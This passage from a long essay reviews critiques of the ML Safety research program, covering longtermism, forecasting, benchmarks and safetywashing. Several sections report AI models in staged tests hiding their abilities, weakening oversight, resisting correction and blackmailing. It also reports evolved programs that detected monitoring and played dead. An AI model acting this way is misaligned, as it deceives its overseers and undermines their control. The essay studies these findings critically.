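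Torres describes two schools within the TESCREAL bundle, accelerationists and "doomers", who look forward to the same digital and space-faring future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way. At least one person grouped under the label, Andreessen, has embraced it. Torres (2023) mentions in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while. The acronym holds up fairly well as a description of a milieu.

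This critique works much worse as a way to judge a piece of research. Gebru and Torres concede, in a statement Jaiswal quotes, that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". If an engineer can work on AGI without the beliefs, another can work on safety without them, so a critic has to show that the beliefs shaped the particular work. For policy, too, the difference over probability is nearly the whole dispute. A government that followed Yudkowsky's advice would negotiate a treaty to stop AI development, while one that followed Andreessen's would leave developers alone.

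Torres's deeper worry is that longtermists multiply tiny probabilities by vast future populations. Brennan replies that people who fear AI generally expect it within decades and don't think the danger is tiny, since nobody reshapes their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. On Brennan's account, Torres and the longtermists disagree about the factual question of how dangerous AI is, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

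*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes an interview in which Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about harms such as biometric surveillance. He answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". His answer includes a forecast, but it also ranks one kind of harm above another. A person could accept the forecast and still insist that governments deal with surveillance this year.

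Bristow and colleagues suggest a way to keep the useful part of the criticism. They borrow from political philosophy the distinction between a concept, such as justice, which nearly everyone values in the abstract, and a conception, which is one detailed account of it. Critics can attack the TESCREAL conception of AI safety, with its hopes for AGI and its view of AGI's place in history, while keeping the concept and working out a better conception of it. Bristow and colleagues add that this calls for a different moral response, in which critics acknowledge good faith where they find it and leave the people they criticize a way back, rather than asking whether the whole agenda is impure.

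### Emily Bender and the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots" among its supporting research. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply published on DAIR's website within days, argues that the harms of "so-called AI" come from the people and corporations that deploy it, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

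In a long passage reposted by Axbom (2023), the critics connected the letter with longtermism. They weren't surprised that it came from an institute they associated with dreams of space colonies and trillions of digital people, but they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. They objected mainly to language that treats a program as an agent, because it persuades users to trust what a chatbot tells them and shifts blame from the company to the machine. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote.

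Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, which they had proposed in 2021. They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the rest. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports Mitchell's view that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and notes that Musk's foundation was a major donor. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

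The point about accountability is sound, but it doesn't conflict with a fear of losing control. A haulage company is responsible for a truck with bad brakes, and the truck can still run away down a hill. The argument about who benefits is harder to assess. Musk started a rival AI company the same year, so suspicion is reasonable in his case. But a six-month halt in training would have been an odd way for the leading companies to promote themselves.

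Some people close to AI ethics separated present harms from future risks less sharply. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, shared a statement against AI harms that Gebru had signed. She also cited her working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention", VentureBeat reported.

Bender came closest to addressing the ML Safety program in August 2023, when she responded to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender (2023) and the sociologist Alex Hanna ask regulators to rely on science that investigates real harms. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, a growing surveillance network, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through the software that manages workers.

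ML Safety could address only some of the harms on this list. A police face-recognition system that flagged the pictures it couldn't handle might prevent some wrongful arrests. But better reliability wouldn't stop wage theft by software that works as the employer intended, and it would make a surveillance network more effective. Research that makes systems do what their operators want can't help people harmed by those operators without limits on who may use the systems and for what.

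### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Bender has since extended her criticism to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the term to a 1950s grant proposal in which John McCarthy needed a label for several unrelated projects. She holds that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She also holds that the idea of intelligence as a single measurable quantity comes from race science, a claim close to what Gebru and Torres argue. She thinks claims about what language models can do are mostly extrapolations from benchmark scores.

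This last objection does bear on Hendrycks's benchmarks, and on his paper's argument from the surprising abilities of larger models. A high score on a test of many school subjects may not show what a company claims it does. But Bender also writes that the systems people call AI are separate and purpose-built, which is no longer true of language models. A single commercial model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a legal contract. Doubts about particular tests don't rule out concerns about general abilities.

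Silva, with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, has tried to measure what Gebru and Torres described. They used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers they counted as safety research, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Several studies had found that toxic-language filters work badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers had published those studies as ethics, although the filters are a safety measure.

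This result follows partly from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro generally classed work on social bias as ethics. They discuss that choice openly and added checks that don't depend on the label, such as whether an abstract describes racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Only three of 254 papers on race did so, which suggests the separation is real. Silva takes it as a sign of the field's intellectual ancestry, but the count can't establish that, since ordinary specialization would also produce the separation.

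Another of their numbers fits poorly with the ideological argument. They counted 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, on controlling AI systems, scheming by those systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. If fear of apocalypse dictated what researchers publish, a reader might expect more papers on these topics. Most of the papers dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacks that expose a model's weaknesses, or training models to follow instructions, all of which are useful to a company that sells chatbots. A critic can answer that Hendrycks planned for a literature that rarely mentions extinction, and abstracts can't settle that dispute. ML Safety also includes the robustness of narrow systems, such as a car's sign detector, which the count leaves out.

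AlgorithmWatch criticizes longtermist influence without relying on the charge of eugenics. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) agree that future people matter and take long-term risks from AI seriously, but they reject AGI as the sole focus. One of their objections is to determinism, because people who treat superintelligence as inevitable ask how to align it and stop asking whether anyone should build it or who should decide. They add that these people then ignore the energy consumed by the race to build it, or expect a future AI to solve the problem by inventing cheap fusion power.

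They also object to the way longtermists calculate, which lets even a 1% chance of extinction outweigh present human rights. The 1% comes from expert opinion, not from counting repeated cases. Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists favor dangers with short, easily modeled causal chains. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, and weak democracies could fail to cooperate, leaving the world unable to deal with a real catastrophe. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and say that longtermists give it far less attention.

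These objections work well against strong longtermism but are much weaker against someone who fears AI for the sake of people now alive. The complaint about probabilities also applies to AlgorithmWatch's own example, since "comparably plausible" is an expert's opinion too, and Loi and colleagues admit that the argument needs empirical research. The charge of determinism fits Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom they quote as confident that his company knows how to build AGI. But people don't campaign against what they think is inevitable, so the charge doesn't fit those who campaign for an international slowdown, as the Center for AI Safety did in 2026.

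Hendrycks's later call for a pause in training the most advanced models weakens another of Loi and colleagues' arguments. They say concern about extinction suits companies because it doesn't threaten their profits: if AI stays under control, business continues, and if it doesn't, money no longer matters. That fits a company that pays for some safety research and carries on, but not a call for a pause.

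AlgorithmWatch instead proposes mostly close inspection of systems in use. It develops ways to assess their effect on fundamental rights, and it found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation protected regional candidates in Germany poorly. It also investigates working conditions and data centers. Loi and colleagues think near-term and long-term research could inform each other if longtermists gave up calculations that let extinction override everything else. The 2021 ML Safety paper uses examples from aircraft, software and stop signs to make its argument and contains no such calculation. By AlgorithmWatch's own standard, others could join this kind of long-term work, unless the paper's authors privately relied on the calculation.

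### How much of this reaches ML Safety

Gebru's central complaint is that people who talk about safety build bigger models. This is a fair description of OpenAI and Anthropic, but CAIS doesn't sell a chatbot, and Hendrycks has warned researchers against speeding up the AI race. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper about whether safety work could do harm, quotes his advice that they should "carefully avoid increasing risks from more powerful AI systems". The center's November 2026 statement against Anthropic resembles what Gebru wrote about the company four years earlier. Hendrycks's 2026 attack on effective altruism is also hard to fit into the bundle.

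The *Wired* article touches on the program at one point, when Gebru mentions an upcoming NeurIPS workshop on AI safety, sponsored by Bankman-Fried's charity and offering unusually large prizes. The description fits the ML Safety workshop that Hendrycks and others held that December. She objects to the money's influence on researchers, and that objection would stand even if every prize went to a paper that made models safer and no more capable.

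A subtler version of the complaint about the race can draw on the philosophers' example of a doomed rock climber. If a climber is bound to fall, helping him get higher first only makes the fall worse. Safety research might do the same for AI by making each new model respectable enough to release. Hendrycks and his colleagues hope to make safeguards cheaper, and a company with cheap safeguards may build faster. It may also point to sound research on backdoors when a journalist asks about its data workers. This is the "co-opting" that Gebru and Torres describe, and good work is easier to co-opt than bad work. But companies can also co-opt fairness audits, which come from the critics' own side, and few people conclude that researchers should stop auditing.

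Hendrycks founded a program that asks researchers to avoid advancing capabilities, but his best-known work helped companies advertise them. Companies used his tests of knowledge and mathematics to show that each model beat the last. He can reply that abilities must be measured before anyone can govern them, and regulators and critics have used the scores too. Still, the benchmarks bring his program closer to the race to build more capable models.

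The criticism that best fits ML Safety is about the word "safety", and it doesn't assume bad faith. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American policy documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counts discrimination among the harms that safety should prevent, while a 2024 California bill was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A system could meet either definition and fail the other. Wang thinks the word's looseness lets communities cooperate without agreeing. Hendrycks hoped to recruit a third of machine learning in this way. But the looseness also lets whoever lists the harms decide whose problems count, so Wang wants people to keep asking "safety for whom?"

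"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", by Hendrycks and his colleagues, has a title that covers all of safety, but its list of problems leaves out present-day discrimination and the treatment of data workers. A researcher who used the list as a guide to the field would learn to look for backdoors and unusual road signs, but not that a toxicity filter can silence the people it was meant to protect.

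## Machine-learning researchers: speculation presented as science

In 2023, several prominent machine-learning researchers argued that talk of human extinction is bad science, an objection that doesn't depend on any view about eugenics or Silicon Valley's donors. They were mostly replying to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 30 or to the fear behind it, not to the research problems that Hendrycks and his colleagues had listed in 2021. Their objection applies to the ML Safety program mainly because the center that runs it also campaigns publicly.

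Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor who did foundational work on machine translation, told VentureBeat in June 2023 that discussion of existential risk was "sucking the air out of the room". He had just read the transcript of a Senate hearing on AI and complained that nobody there had proposed anything about present harms, such as military uses, or benefits, such as better health care. Cho had worked with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known signatories, and respected them, but he thought the press was treating them as heroes in a field that thousands of people had built. He also thought that any prediction of existential risk depends on one person's sense of what is likely and how bad it would be.

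Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio. AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him calling fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", and TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he likened such fears to an "apocalyptic cult". Two of Bengio's colleagues in Montreal, Lajoie and Sridhar, criticized the center's statement in the magazine *Noema*. On the day the statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

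Some of the critics had a commercial interest in AI. Aidan Gomez, who told the Financial Times that extinction fears were a distraction from "real risks with this technology", runs the AI company Cohere (Fortune, 2023). LeCun's employer also built language models. Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning to a large online audience, complained in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that the fear was scaring young people away from the field. That is a reason to dislike the claim that AI could cause extinction, but it isn't evidence against it.

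The AI professor Nello Cristianini made a milder and more useful criticism in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, written that week. Cristianini supported reducing any risk but wanted the signatories to explain how AI could cause human extinction.

### The missing mechanism

Many machine-learning researchers found the old answer to that question unconvincing. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would do better if it stayed switched on and had more money, computing power and influence. A capable enough system might therefore seek these things and resist anyone who tried to stop it. When Bostrom set out the argument at length in 2014, nobody had a system capable enough to test it on.

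Ben Garfinkel, one of its more careful critics, worked at Bostrom's own institute. In a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel objected to predicting an AI's behavior from what most possible goals would lead it to do. Most possible ways of building an airplane leave at least one window open, but engineers don't choose among them at random. Similarly, training favors some goals over others, so counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which ones a system will end up with. Garfinkel also distrusted vague terms like "general intelligence" and the assumption that one system would suddenly leap ahead of all others. If progress were gradual, people should see mild versions of the dangerous behavior long before extreme ones.

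The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made the same prediction more playfully. In a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023), Brooks expects annoying machines first, then "really grumpy machines", long before murderous ones. Brooks meant this as reassurance, but it is also a testable forecast.

Garfinkel still wanted the field to grow, but he wouldn't have asked for millions of dollars if the case had rested only on a few recent blog posts. So in 2020, someone who shared the worry about existential risk was already raising the complaint about speculation.

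### Where the percentages come from

Narayanan returned to the subject in July 2024 with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow researcher at Princeton. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, goes through the three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic.

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as one, but neither bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. A forecaster with a good theory can sometimes do without close precedents. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact larger than any they have observed, because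 they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases. Nobody has such a theory for AI, so estimates of the risk rest on personal judgment, or "feelings dressed up as numbers", as Narayanan and Kapoor put it.

Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but a quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Among forecasters with strong records on other questions, the median was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds.

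A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their forecasts of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the exact probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly overstates the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster. If the probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second under a standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule. The first rule also gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen, so an unsure forecaster has good reason to round very small probabilities up.

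These arguments are very good against anyone who gives a government a figure of "10%" as though it had been measured, but they don't show that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it and because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. Garfinkel, posting as bgarfinkel on the effective altruism movement's forum, similarly observes that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyze. This could happen if first guesses about a danger are alarming and only further study can revise them. But suspecting that the published figures are biased doesn't give us a better estimate.

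A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because anyone can see who keeps predicting AI progress correctly. This works for questions with an answer in a year or two, such as when a model will pass a certain test, but it can't work for extinction.

Individual experts can also change their opinions quickly. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his latest research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". Changing one's mind because of new results is good scientific practice, but it is awkward for a government that based a policy on the earlier opinion.

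Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about public policy, especially proposals to restrict the open release of AI models. The center's statement contains no percentage, but it ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which requires some idea of how large the risk is.

### A survey of 111 experts

People who fear extinction think others doubt the risk because they haven't read the arguments. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew parallels between doubts about AI risk and other kinds of scientific skepticism, and suggested ways to reduce those doubts. Field (2025) used Yampolskiy's classification of objections to survey experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

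Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. They reported how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short article and rated the statements again.

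Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field sees two groups, one that regards AI as a tool people can control and another that regards it as an agent they may not be able to control.

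The best-known finding is that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" well (the problem of supervising systems that can do more than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

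These relationships are weaker than Field's conclusion suggests. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Familiarity had almost no relationship with whether people agreed that researchers should be concerned, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09.

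The survey also can't show that ignorance causes skepticism. People who already fear AI have more reason to learn the field's vocabulary. The few safety researchers knew the terms and firmly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation. A skeptic may also have heard and rejected the argument that a clever machine would resist being switched off, but not know the term for it. The reading exercise came closest to testing whether information changes minds, and it barely changed anyone's views, though a five-minute article is a weak test. One participant complained that the reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

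Nine in ten of the people Field wrote to didn't answer, and people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply. The 77% is therefore a poor estimate of what AI researchers as a whole think. The survey gives stronger evidence that many accomplished researchers don't know the arguments by name.

Field borrows a distinction from Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2021 ML Safety paper. People who take an engineering approach look for problems in existing systems that are already serious or likely to get worse, while those who take a philosophical approach reason about the limit of very advanced systems. The paper clearly takes the engineering approach, and critics who share that approach object instead to the kind of engineering it represents.

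### Safety as a property of the whole system

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then both at the AI Now Institute in New York, think AI safety researchers pay too much attention to the model and too little to the people and organizations around it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three categories from the 2016 "Concrete Problems" paper with real failures. Its newest citations are from 2020, so Raji and Dobbe were evidently not thinking of the ML Safety program.

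One of their cases is the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian. In the 2016 vocabulary this was a failure of "safe exploration", meaning that a system did harm while it was still learning, and Uber was using such trips to gather data. Uber had put an operator in the car to take over in an emergency, but the operator was looking at a phone. A safety researcher might call this "absent supervision" and try to design a car that stays safe when nobody is watching it.

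The National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber's managers could review how their operators behaved and warn the careless ones, but rarely did. It blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A researcher who relied on the 2016 categories would have had no reason to examine how the company was managed.

A detector that recognized people outside crosswalks would also have saved her, and Hendrycks and his colleagues ask for tests of such unusual situations. But Uber's managers could have started checking on operators that same week, without any advance in machine learning. Technical research can distract from such remedies if it is the only work people call safety.

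In another case, machine learning may not have suited the job at all. A cancer center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an adviser built with IBM's Watson system. Privacy law prevented the system from using patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. The project ended before any doctor relied on it for a real patient.

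Dobbe, by then at Delft University of Technology, developed the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025). The paper criticizes the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts chaired by Bengio had just produced. Dobbe draws mainly on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose book the 2021 paper also cites, and takes from her the distinction between reliability and safety.

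Dobbe thinks the international report confuses reliability with safety by defining safety largely as the avoidance of harmful outputs. A reliable part does its job consistently, and an engineer can test it in isolation. Safety depends on how all the parts work together, including the operators, their training and the rules they follow. A reliable part can still make people less safe, as when a government uses an accurate face-recognition system to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but this can be acceptable because pilots receive updated measurements and know how to respond to a sudden change.

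A general-purpose model has no fixed surroundings, so on this view nobody can call the model safe or unsafe by itself. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical users should choose something simpler. Gebru and Torres gave nearly the same advice because general-purpose models lack a specification.

Much of this applies to ML Safety. Even its work on the wider setting offers little guidance on how a company should supervise its test drivers. But the weather example has a limit. Pilots can work around a bad forecast because they know roughly how forecasts go wrong, and a weather model performs the same whether or not somebody is testing it. If a language model performs differently when tested, the people designing the system around it will have false information about the model, and somebody has to study the model itself to discover the difference.

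### "Safetywashing"

The Center for AI Safety published its own criticism of the field's scientific standards in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The title is the paper's word for presenting an ordinary improvement in capability as an advance in safety. Hendrycks supplied the idea and wrote part of the paper.

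The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on a dozen tests of ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They used the combination that best separated the models, which captured about 71% of the differences in their scores. They then ranked the models by capability and on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable model always looked safer, and −1 means that it always looked less safe. For comparison, pairs of ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68, and the researchers counted anything below 0.40 as low.

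| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, gender and race | 0.33 |
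| RMS calibration error | Stating confidence accurately | 0.20 |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on safeguards | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could raise its score on these just by training a bigger model, and then announce progress on safety.

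The choice of formula alone can cause the confusion. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, the score equals the average of (a − c)² plus the average of a(1 − a), where c is the confidence a model states and a is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another states 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.24 and 0.09, so the second looks safer only because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. When the researchers kept only the first part and took its square root, as in the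 table, the correlation fell to 0.20.

Ren and colleagues criticize their own side as harshly as any outside critic does. They call alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning down from imagined catastrophes to research topics, "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. They say people often accept a paper as safety research because of who wrote it, and that applicants have an incentive to describe capability work as safety to please grant-makers. They also note that scalable oversight had become popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic while most AI researchers ignored it. Their criticism extends to earlier work that Hendrycks co-wrote, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs on which scores correlated at 0.98 with scores on ordinary image recognition.

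Their result also gives AI ethics researchers an argument that discrimination belonged on the 2021 list of problems that Hendrycks and his colleagues chose partly because bigger models would not solve them. All three of the main bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability, so scaling alone would probably not fix what they measure.

A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, and Ren and colleagues conclude only that safety researchers should spend their time elsewhere. They left out hidden backdoors and the detection of unusual inputs because those areas had no well-established benchmarks, so much of the program's own work on monitoring wasn't tested.

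*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks using the methods of safety engineering. It found that 81% tested only for known, predefined risks and that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which leave out how bad each failure is and how often the situation comes up. An older Claude model, for example, refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 95% of hateful ones, but given how often people make each kind of request, it would let through about seven times as many hateful requests as self-harm ones.

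Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models as agents that use tools to carry out tasks. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if recorded actions were unsafe, and 52.7% of its records show unsafe actions. Under the official scoring rule, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models. The models' official scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a general-knowledge test, but their ability to clear harmless records had a correlation of only 0.16. So whether a benchmark measures capability can depend on which of its numbers a company reports. The researchers also corrected a mistake of their own, since a strong trade-off they saw between two of the benchmarks with seven models vanished with 18.

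Developers of safety benchmarks share some of these doubts. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a set of interviews from November, several didn't know whether anyone used their work, and some questioned whether such benchmarks meant much.

### What models have done since

When LeCun and Cho spoke in 2023, people who feared AI had little misbehavior to point to, but they have much more now. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, reports that models in staged tests have hidden their abilities, weakened the oversight they were under, resisted correction and used coercion to reach a goal. Musheno adds that nobody has shown that a released model has a lasting aim incompatible with human control.

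Wang and colleagues put 21 models through fictional scenarios in which each could blackmail someone or leak information. Models that knew more tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behavior. They ran each model only once and treat the result as exploratory. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 benchmarks, notes preliminary evidence from several teams that more capable models misbehave more. It adds that agents often recognize an action as unsafe and take it anyway.

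This bears on Garfinkel's doubt, in 2020, that machines would struggle to grasp human preferences, since they can learn other subtle things that nobody can spell out. He was right about understanding, and ETHICS scores rise with capability as he would have expected, but good conduct has not followed as reliably. Somewhat encouragingly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, finds that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than extra capability alone would predict.

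Researchers can now measure whether a system resists correction and compare models on that measure, so the claim that nobody can test any part of the extinction scenario is out of date. Brooks and Garfinkel were right that milder trouble would come first. But Brooks's reassurance holds only if people act on that early warning, and Hendrycks and his colleagues made much the same argument for starting safety work early.

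Recent progress has also weakened the objection that powerful AI is too distant to worry about. In 2023 LeCun expected machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, but thought it would take years if not decades, according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. Years now looks much more plausible than decades, because models can do research-level mathematics and long programming jobs. The 42% in Field's survey who thought AGI was too far off to worry about answered before most of that progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is harder to refute. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect the economic and social effects to take decades, however fast the models improve, because people and companies adopt new tools slowly.

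Other parts of the objection still stand. Most of the evidence comes from scenarios that researchers wrote, and some of those researchers worry about how to interpret it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a 2025 paper that compares research on scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals) with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. In both cases, a close-knit group of researchers hoped or feared they would find a mind like ours, and may have read too much into what they saw. Academics were suspicious of AI safety researchers before the scheming experiments. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares this suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

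In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs accept that behavior seen in the laboratory may not occur in ordinary use, and they have begun to collect real-world incidents. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in March 2026 that he did not see "very significant scheming or collusion in models". In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he calls this perhaps the most important good news in the field because it lets developers use some models to monitor others, though he doesn't think alignment is solved.

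The skeptics' studies need the same scrutiny, because a finding that AI can't do something may apply only to an old model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic papers about AI's abilities, using "Safetywashing" as its template, and recommends that researchers report exactly which model they tested and how.

The new evidence gives the least support to percentage estimates of extinction risk. A test can measure how often a model resorts to blackmail in a made-up office, but nobody knows how to convert that rate into the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100, and forecasters still have no reference class for such an event.

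## Did the program play down its concern with extinction?

The researchers who called extinction a distraction in 2023 were responding to people who had publicly said they feared it. Hendrycks and his co-authors had said much less about extinction in 2021. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" dealt with stop signs, malware and hidden backdoors, and a professor could have assigned it to a class without realizing that its lead author worried about extinction. Critics who say Hendrycks and his co-authors played down their motives first have to show that they did so deliberately, which Hendrycks himself confirmed within a month of publication.

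### Two sets of reasons

In October 2021 Hendrycks wrote a long comment on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, whose readers already took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. He wrote that he and his co-authors had avoided phrases such as "AGI" so as not to alienate readers, because research devoted entirely to AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics and many people in industry. They had treated existential risk the same way, and to prevent "needless dismissiveness" they "kept x-risks implicit", hinted at them, or wrote "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks added that he would have enjoyed explaining at length how detecting unusual inputs could reduce existential risks.

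He then went through the paper's problems and explained the connections to existential risk that he had left out. For some problems, these explanations differ greatly from the paper's.

| Problem | Reason offered to machine-learning researchers | Reason offered to newsletter readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, extreme events | Self-driving cars and trading programs fail in unusual conditions | A powerful system could go off the rails and threaten humanity |
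| Unusual inputs | Operators need warning of hazards and new kinds of misuse | Detectors could expose engineered microbes, deceptive AI and rogue AI |
| Honest outputs | Supervisors need an accurate picture of what a model knows | Honest models are less likely to make a "treacherous turn" |
| Value clarification | Society will face new ethical questions, such as how to deal fairly with automation | Humanity might lock in bad values or spread a moral catastrophe across the cosmos |
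| Cybersecurity | Attackers could take over AI systems or damage power grids | Weak security could let advanced models spread, which might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons |

Bostrom uses "treacherous turn" to describe an AI behaving well for as long as people can stop it and turning against them once they can't. Hendrycks and his co-authors came close to describing one in the paper. They mentioned small self-copying computer programs that evolved to notice when a researcher was monitoring them, played dead, and behaved differently afterwards. They also mentioned that Volkswagen built cars that cheated emissions tests. From such cases they concluded that an advanced system might learn to deceive people, without any malice, because deception wins approval. A newsletter reader would have recognized this as the first part of a familiar account of how AI could cause human extinction,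 but the paper, which was addressed to academics, left extinction out.

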